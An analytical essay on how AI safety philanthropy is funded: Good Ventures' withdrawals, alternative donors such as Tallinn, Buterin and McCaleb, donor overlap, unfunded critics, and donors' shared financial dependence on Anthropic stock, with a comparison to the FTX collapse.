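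A pooled fund weakens the conflict of interest in one respect, because an evaluator that receives a grant from Longview may not know whose money it is and so has no particular donor to please. But the fund's managers know, and they want those donors to give again. If the fund's reports are also private, a reader of the evaluator's work has little chance of tracing its funding to those donors.

Refusing all gifts from people in the industry would exclude the employees best able to judge safety projects, though they are often also the ones with the most to lose from the findings. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has been a severe critic of EA, told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic employees spent their money on improving their own industry, because it is the subject they know best. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable carries inherent risks,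 and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable.

### Groupthink and the case against it

Strict donation rules would not solve groupthink. AI safety took its present form largely because effective altruists judged it important, neglected and tractable, so many people at the organisations that monitor Anthropic see the world much as its employees do. METR could refuse every donation from those employees and still hire from the same small community. Transformer argues that if Anthropic's employees give the field billions of dollars, one worldview will become even more prominent.

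Dagens PS objects more broadly that philanthropy gives a few very rich people too much say over which problems society tackles. It calls this especially troubling for AI, because Anthropic makes money from the technology it wants to make safe. The objection would apply equally if none of the donors had ties to effective altruism. Replacing EA advisers with others might bring in different opinions, but Anthropic's shareholders would still choose which problems to fund.

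One reply is that the donors don't all think alike. Few of Anthropic's staff are known to have pledged donations, and even committed effective altruists disagree about whether to put AI, global health or animals first. Money given for bed nets through GiveWell follows EA advice but doesn't narrow the range of opinion in AI safety.

Some charities outside AI are spending money to prepare for the expected donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. Some households have no phone, so it secured investments to build up a supply of handsets costing about $15 each. The donations it is preparing for are still a guess, and its chief executive, Nick Allardice, calls himself cautiously optimistic. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, and a large role for midsize donors. He says effective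 altruists have learned since FTX collapsed not to depend too heavily on any single funder.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave another reply in July 2026. He said Coefficient might grow a lot, but there was plenty of room for other organisations and approaches, and he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He has good information about how many donors are asking for advice, but also a reason to reassure people who dislike Coefficient's influence. He was talking about philanthropy in general, where Coefficient is one large funder among many. In AI safety it is by far the largest, so his forecast could be wrong for that field even if it is right for philanthropy overall.

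## Do these donors pay for work that Open Philanthropy would not?

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy's staff appealed for more AI safety funders. They conceded that they provided a large share of the field's funding and probably had blind spots, and argued that in policy work it matters whose money a group takes. According to Coefficient Giving, a right-of-centre group benefits from funders known to be right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Good Ventures can't meet that need by giving more.

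The staff also wanted more money for projects they already liked. They estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. If the field is that short of money, a donor who funds the same work as Good Ventures still does some good, but she doesn't make the field more varied. If she gives $1 million to a group that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded, the group is no better off, but Good Ventures has $1 million left for the next project on its advisers' list. A donor who funds something Good Ventures refuses to fund changes what the field does, even if she has known Moskovitz for years.

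### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also said that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. Its leaders said they had spread themselves too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more "bought in" to. They apologised to the grantees and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

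Tallinn, a much smaller donor, could probably have paid for everything Good Ventures dropped in AI safety. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A tenth of that is about $17 million, less than the $24 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds distributed that year. The comparison is approximate because Good Ventures may have drawn the boundaries of its focus areas differently.

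Moskovitz gave his reasons in comments on the EA Forum. Other people kept describing the decision as a matter of reputation, he wrote, but he cared about what he was responsible for and no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He blamed the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from who holds it and what it is associated with. He thought it made room for people he did not want to support, even at events the rationalists did not run.

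He also said that each new cause took some of his energy, even if it cost little. He thought he could be persuaded to fund insect welfare, but would much prefer that someone who felt strongly about it took over. For a long time he had deferred to his advisers on such things, until it became too much.

Moskovitz did not want to be the field's only large funder. He wrote that he seemed to have power over Open Philanthropy because it lacked other donors for the unusual projects, and that he would happily leave its board. This agrees with Jack Lewars's description of a market with one buyer. In such a market, projects the buyer dislikes go unfunded, whether or not he wants that.

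### Lightcone Infrastructure

The best-documented case is Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven. Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw its funding before the 2024 announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

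The rest of the support ended after the announcement. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Good Ventures would not accept any further recommendation to fund it. As he understood the rule, it excluded almost any project that did even a small amount of "rationality community building". He attributed this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation, and believed most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Habryka was asking readers for $3 million at the time, so he had reason to present the refusal as unrelated to merit, but Good Ventures had told its former grantees much the same thing.

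Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another founder of cryptocurrency businesses, were among the donors who helped Lightcone through 2023. They gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone had also lost the support of FTX's foundation, so these gifts made up for that loss as much as for Open Philanthropy's partial withdrawal.

Tallinn's support is larger and more complicated. He lent about $16 million for the hotel that became Lighthaven, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, and Lightcone has been paying about $1 million a year in interest on the property. If all the interest goes to Tallinn, most of the $1.311 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone in 2025 would return to him.

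Tallinn also contributed to a $1.7 million payment that settled the FTX estate's lawsuit against Lightcone. In return, he planned to donate only half of what his evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld a total of $1.29 million. The fund's published recommendation may therefore overstate how much new money Lightcone received.

The Lightcone team's friendships have also cost it money. Habryka estimated that about half of the fund's evaluators have historically had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with his team. In a small community, conflict-of-interest rules often exclude the people who would be most likely to replace a lost funder.

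Other donors only partly replaced Open Philanthropy's money, and Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. For 2026 it sought $2 million from the public. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists $1,457,155 raised, just above the $1.4 million below which Habryka expected to close the organisation. Tallinn and Buterin paid for work that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund, and without them Lightcone might not have lasted that long. Both have had ties to the rationalists for many years, which probably made them more willing to help.

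### MIRI and campaigns to stop AI

It is less clear whether Good Ventures ever refused to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) newer work on policy and public communication, because MIRI may not have asked. In 2020, when MIRI was mainly a research organisation, Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million over two years. MIRI's leaders announced in early 2024 that they would put policy and public communication first, and they now argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

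Tallinn, at least, supports the new work. His fund recommended about thirty times as much for MIRI in 2025 as in 2024, though all but $215,000 of the 2025 amount depends on matching donations. He has also offered to help pay for MIRI's campaign if enough other people want it too.

Buterin gave to MIRI in 2021, before it turned to advocacy, so the gift is weak evidence of what he would support now. He might well object to MIRI's political campaigns, since he has criticised those that the Future of Life Institute runs with his money.

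Groups that began as protest or lobbying campaigns have done worse with these donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations include neither PauseAI, whose American branch has received no money from Coefficient, nor ControlAI, which lobbies politicians to prohibit superintelligence. The list doesn't show who applied, so Tallinn's evaluators may not have rejected them. But it does suggest that although Tallinn favours slowing AI down, the people he funds to argue for it are mostly ones he has known for years.

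### Conservative policy groups

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that some conservative policy groups might not suit Good Ventures. They didn't say which groups Good Ventures had turned down, or whether it objected to their politics. By then, Good Ventures had already become willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

Tallinn had been funding this kind of work for two years. The three recommendations for the Foundation for American Innovation since the second half of 2023 total about $1.48 million, and each was larger than the last. Tallinn was paying for the type of group that Good Ventures' advisers had trouble finding funding for, though it isn't known whether Good Ventures declined to support this particular think tank.

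But his money solves only part of the problem. The staff thought such groups would benefit from funders whom other conservatives recognise as their own. A Republican congressional aide who looked up the think tank's donors would probably not find an Estonian who warns about human extinction more reassuring than Moskovitz. To reassure people like that aide, the field needs American conservatives to donate, and neither Buterin nor Anthropic's cofounders are an obvious substitute.

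### Insects and digital minds

Good Ventures also stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. That funding had paid for much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months, according to a comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. The Navigation Fund, which McCaleb finances, promised to sustain the group's insect work through 2026, but the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The commenter believed, more tentatively, that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant money for research on digital sentience. It had raised some elsewhere, but had no long-term commitments.

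None of these projects aims to prevent an AI catastrophe, but research on digital sentience often depends on the same donors as AI safety. McCaleb, rather than Tallinn or Buterin, stepped in here. He helped two organisations that Good Ventures had partly or wholly stopped supporting, Lightcone and Rethink Priorities, and the causes he funded were quite different. With a few more donors like him, the field would be less exposed to a change of mind by the couple behind Good Ventures, even if all the donors knew each other.

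A funder's refusal can also affect research after the funder changes its mind. By October 2025 Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds again, but in the meantime researchers who needed to plan for several years had reason to choose another subject. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had made people more cautious about what they said and did, and wrote that he had not intended this. New donors can replace a lost grant more easily than they can reassure a researcher who has seen a topic lose its main funder within months.

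### Who gets money from everyone?

In these cases the funders disagree, but elsewhere in the field the same donors support the same groups. Perhaps the clearest example is LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. Its initial backers, who provided about $30 million, included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. This is weak evidence of a clique, because Bengio is among the most cited scientists alive and all three would presumably have heard of him without one another's help.

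MIRI is a more telling example, because few people outside the field would have thought of funding it. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Buterin have all funded it, though not all for the same kind of work. All three have also funded Lightcone. These two organisations are the most at odds with Good Ventures' current preferences, but it once supported both, so Tallinn and Buterin did not discover organisations that Open Philanthropy had overlooked.

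Open Philanthropy's own list of successes, however, overlaps little with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025. In Open Philanthropy's October appeal, the staff named ten projects or organisations as examples of what philanthropy had achieved. They included Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist control; the data group Epoch AI; and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Only two of the ten, RAND and the research training programme MATS, appear in the fund's recommendations. The others may not have applied, perhaps because Open Philanthropy already covered their costs. Still, Tallinn's fund is plainly doing more than giving extra money to the groups Open Philanthropy favours.

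Anthropic's staff can't yet be compared in this way because the recipients of their gifts are mostly unknown, so nobody can say whether any group is funded by every donor discussed here.

### The critics nobody funds

Some researchers think the focus on human extinction is a mistake. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI companies already do, such as discrimination and the exploitation of the workers who label their data. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to study such problems outside the industry. Tallinn's 2025 list includes neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies.

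A donor who thinks AI may kill everyone has little reason to pay people to argue that it won't, and Gebru might not accept the money. But a field can hardly find out whether its central assumption is wrong if every researcher it pays already accepts that assumption. Tallinn's fund has come closest to supporting people outside that group. Its Fairness Track supported a university laboratory that studies responsible AI, and other evaluators recommended $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the social harms of technology. Both grants went to people who worry about present harms, neither to a prominent opponent of existential-risk thinking.

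According to Transformer, Leif Wenar and others complain instead that Coefficient and similar advisers know less than they think they do. Torres worries that donors' values may change once they are rich, a risk that effective altruists themselves have discussed for years.

Funding critics would cost these donors little, so the obstacle is their choice of what to fund. A grant of $1 million a year to sceptical researchers would be about 3% of what Tallinn's evaluators recommended in 2025, and 0.1% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient is expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

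### What a different circle funds

Several large donors to AI work have few or no ties to effective altruism. What they fund gives some idea of how the field might look if it had started outside that movement.

Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is closest to the existing field. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 research projects on AI safety, mostly at universities. Its grantees study technical questions familiar to Open Philanthropy's grantees, such as how to test whether an AI system will behave safely. It also helped to start LawZero alongside Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Schmidt came to the subject through Google rather than through GiveWell or LessWrong, yet his organisation supports some of the same people. Donors to technical research may choose the same recipients partly because the number of good laboratories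 is limited.

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to protecting against the risks of AI, which it calls AI resilience. It did not say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, several times as much as Tallinn. Its early grants had almost nothing to do with AI safety. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 American community nonprofits, about $195,000 each, to help with education, economic opportunity and local services. Few effective altruists would have chosen these recipients, but the foundation's grants for AI resilience could go to the same laboratories that Coefficient supports.

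The sharpest contrast is with Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 its members promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, the arts and humanities, labour and the economy, and security. That is $100 million a year, about three times what Tallinn's evaluators recommended in 2025 and a tenth of what Coefficient expects to direct from Good Ventures to AI in 2026. Human extinction is not one of the coalition's five subjects. Its members tend to ask who gains and loses from AI, and to look to trade unions, artists, teachers and civil rights groups for answers.

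This circle does fund the critics. Ford and MacArthur were among the foundations that gave Gebru's institute its first $3.7 million. But these foundations have shown much less interest in whether people could lose control of an advanced AI system. If Anthropic's donors gave half their AI money on these foundations' advice, it would support work on subjects that Tallinn and Good Ventures have mostly not funded. Lightcone and MIRI would probably get none of it and would still need Tallinn's money.

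## Do these donors' fortunes depend on the same company?

A fall in Anthropic's share price could hurt several donors at once, even if they had never met. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined it, and Anthropic's staff have earned much of their pay in stock. A charity that loses Good Ventures' support may find a replacement in Tallinn or the newly rich staff, but the new donor would hold largely the same investment, despite having different opinions. Among the field's best-known large donors, only Vitalik Buterin has no reported stake in Anthropic.

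### What happened to Moskovitz and Tuna's stake?

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

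Moskovitz has said the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which most people would take to mean Good Ventures, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that they did not go to Coefficient. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public stocks, but it lumps private holdings together, so it doesn't show whether the foundation holds the shares.

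The size of the stake is uncertain too. In mid-November 2025, Forbes estimated its value at $500 million, about 0.27% of the $183 billion valuation from Anthropic's previous large funding round. The same percentage of the $1.5 trillion listing valuation would be about $4 billion, or somewhat less after accounting for shares issued since then. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8%, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the listing valuation.

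Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. If that $21 billion hasn't changed much, the Anthropic shares now make up between a sixth and a third of what the couple can give, compared with about 2% a year earlier. Most of the money behind Coefficient still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook wealth, but more of it now depends on Anthropic.

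The shared investment hasn't made Moskovitz an ally of Anthropic's management. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz, once a nonvoting observer on the company's board, said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. If Anthropic did so and its share price fell, his nonprofit would have less to give away. His statement is therefore some evidence that the holding hasn't silenced him, though he had already given up any personal profit from it.

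Substack writer Kevin Bass argued, in a post that Protos reported but did not verify, that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity helps fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient. METR tests Anthropic's models. It refuses money from AI companies but uses their models for free. The financial connection is real, but Bass overstates it. Good Ventures could pay for METR many times over without selling any Anthropic shares, and nobody has shown that proceeds from the stake have reached METR.

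### How many independent sources are there?

Counting donors overstates a field's security when they own the same thing. A better measure is the effective number of sources, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the fraction of the money that comes from source 1, and so on. Five equal donors with unrelated fortunes each supply 0.2 of the money. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, five of those make 0.2, and 1/0.2 = 5. If four of the five hold the same stock, they count as a single source that supplies 0.8, and the result is

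1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 1.5

The charity still has five people to telephone, but it has little more protection against a crash than it would have with one donor.

The same formula can be applied roughly to the wealth that might reach AI safety and other causes. At the listing price of $83, the cofounders' pledges were worth $112 billion, the employees' pledges and company match about $66 billion, and Tallinn's stake $15.6 billion by Forbes's estimate. Moskovitz and Tuna have about $25 billion, counting their Anthropic shares at the lower figure. Treating these as four separate donors gives an effective number of about 2.7. About 90% of the money is in Anthropic stock, so grouping it by investment, as Anthropic stock and everything else, lowers the number to 1.2.

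This calculation includes wealth that may never go to charity, since Tallinn hasn't said what he will do with his shares. It also treats the couple's other $21 billion as completely independent of Anthropic, which is too generous. Technology shares often fall together. For n equal donors whose fortunes are equally volatile, a common adjustment is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their fortunes, from 0 if they move independently to 1 if they always move together. Suppose one donor holds Anthropic stock, another holds OpenAI stock, and the correlation is 0.6. They count as 2/1.6, or 1.25 sources. The OpenAI Foundation's arrival as a funder therefore adds a new decision-maker, but it may add much less protection against a slump in AI.

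### If the share price halves

The table shows what a fall from $83 to $41.50 would do if nobody sold beforehand.

| Holding | At $83 | At $41.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cofounders' pledges | $112 billion | $56 billion |
| Employees' pledges and match | $66 billion | $33 billion |
| Tallinn's estimated stake | $15.6 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $35 billion |
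| Moskovitz and Tuna's estimated stake | $4–12 billion | $2–6 billion |

The amounts in the first three rows alone would fall by about $97 billion. A drop of that size is easy to imagine because a rise in the stock has already added about as much. The stock traded at around $78 three trading days after its debut, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026), and had reached about $121 by 3 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. Those nine days added roughly $100 billion to the cofounders' pledges, the employees' pledges and match, and Tallinn's stake.

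The share price also determines when Anthropic's board can next add to the Public Benefit Fund's stake. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives the threshold as about $124.50, and in early December the stock was within 3% of that price.

Even if Anthropic's share price halved, these donors would still have far more than AI safety has ever received. Tallinn's remaining $7.8 billion would fund about 150 years of grants at his 2024 rate. The drop would be more dangerous for groups that had expanded because they expected larger gifts. Suppose ten Anthropic employees each promise a charity 1,000 shares. At the listing price, the charity can plan on $830,000. If the price halves before the shares arrive, it gets $415,000 but still owes the salaries it agreed to pay. Having ten donors instead of one doesn't reduce the loss, because they all promised the same stock.

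Money that donors have already moved into cash or other investments is safer from this risk. The Future of Life Institute sold Buterin's dog-themed tokens years ago, and a fall in Anthropic's value would barely affect it unless its sister charity, the Lightcone Foundation, has since bought Anthropic stock. Such money can still lose value, as the institute's investments did in 2022.

Anthropic's donors have so far sold little of their stock. According to Financial Express, each cofounder sold 3,378,378 shares in the public offering. At $83 a share, that comes to $280 million before tax, about 1.4% of each cofounder's holding. Lock-ups prevent most other sales until spring, and some staff may not want to sell even then. Transformer reported before the listing that buyers were struggling to find sellers, because many employees thought the company was worth more than its valuation.

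Donors who worry about AI have one argument for keeping their Anthropic stock. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably be worth a lot just when safety work is most urgent. The argument fails if a serious accident or a government order to stop training makes safety research more valuable but sharply lowers the share price.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety already lost a major donor when FTX crashed. The company's founder, the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By Longterm Wiki's rough figures, the fund distributed $132 million in 262 grants within about four months, including some $32 million for AI safety. The $132 million was about 0.6% of the fortune he had promised.

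FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's entire team resigned, saying the fund probably couldn't honour its commitments, and Longterm Wiki puts the unpaid grants at about $160 million. Some groups had already hired staff or signed leases because they had been promised grants. The collapse also affected organisations well outside EA, such as the news outlet ProPublica, which Bankman-Fried's family foundation had supported.

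Recipients who had already been paid were also at risk, because a charity could spend a grant in good faith and have to repay it a year later. The people running the bankruptcy wanted to recover money for FTX's customers, and they treated past donations as part of what the customers were owed. One settlement recovered $22.5 million from charitable recipients, according to Longterm Wiki. Lightcone's $1.7 million settlement came from the same effort.

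Open Philanthropy was the most important source of replacement money. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the EA community. Grantees could apply if FTX had never paid them, or if they wanted to set aside the money they had received and return it to creditors. Open Philanthropy also gave $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other work. Nonlinear, a much smaller organisation in the movement, had announced emergency funding by 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing. Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped Lightcone the next year.

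The rescue was only partial. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new grants aimed at protecting the long-term future, a category that included AI safety. It kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. But the collapse could delay funding even for a new applicant who had never received money from FTX, while the remaining large funder decided what to do.

FTX was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Fortune, it invested $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold shares in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, puts the estate's holding at roughly 8% of the company. An 8% stake would be worth $120 billion at the listing valuation, though later share issues would have reduced the percentage. If FTX had been an honest business and kept the shares, Bankman-Fried might now be another EA donor whose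 fortune depended on Anthropic.

### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic's business is very different from FTX's. It sells a product that many companies pay for, and it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. Even Protos, which compared Dario Amodei with Bankman-Fried, noted that nobody accuses Amodei of stealing customers' deposits.

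Repayment is also much less of a worry. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that employees' gifts of legitimately earned equity wouldn't be clawed back even if the whole AI industry collapsed. An engineer who donates her shares is giving away her own property, and the company's later creditors would normally have no claim on it. His argument applies less clearly to the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic owns it. If Anthropic failed, its creditors could probably pursue whatever the fund still held, although most of that might be Anthropic shares that had lost their value.

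But an honest, profitable company can still lose half its market value. MarketBeat cites one analysis that found Anthropic would need about $1 trillion of annual revenue within a decade to justify its early December price. It also mentions more than $900 billion of spending commitments on computing and infrastructure. A price based on expectations of that much growth could fall sharply after a modest disappointment.

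There are also more donors than in 2022, which gives charities some protection, but until these donors sell their shares, their fortunes all depend on the same share price. IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes* relays a report that at least 400 early employees are worth $100 million or more. They won't all change their minds about a charity on the same day, so a charity they support is safer than one that relies on a single founder. Once their lock-ups end, they will also sell at different times, so some will have cash when others have only shares.

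Charities can reduce the risk by waiting for donated shares to arrive before they hire, and by selling the shares quickly. A donor-advised fund can also sell donated shares, after which the money no longer depends on Anthropic. If the fund keeps the shares because the donor expects them to rise, the charity still bears the risk of a crash.

If Anthropic's price collapsed, Coefficient would again be the obvious place to apply. Its main donors could still help, since they would lose up to about a fifth of their wealth if the price halved and up to about a third if it went to zero. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. At that rate, the couple's other $21 billion would last about ten years without investment returns, and less if Coefficient also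 had to replace what Anthropic's donors had promised.
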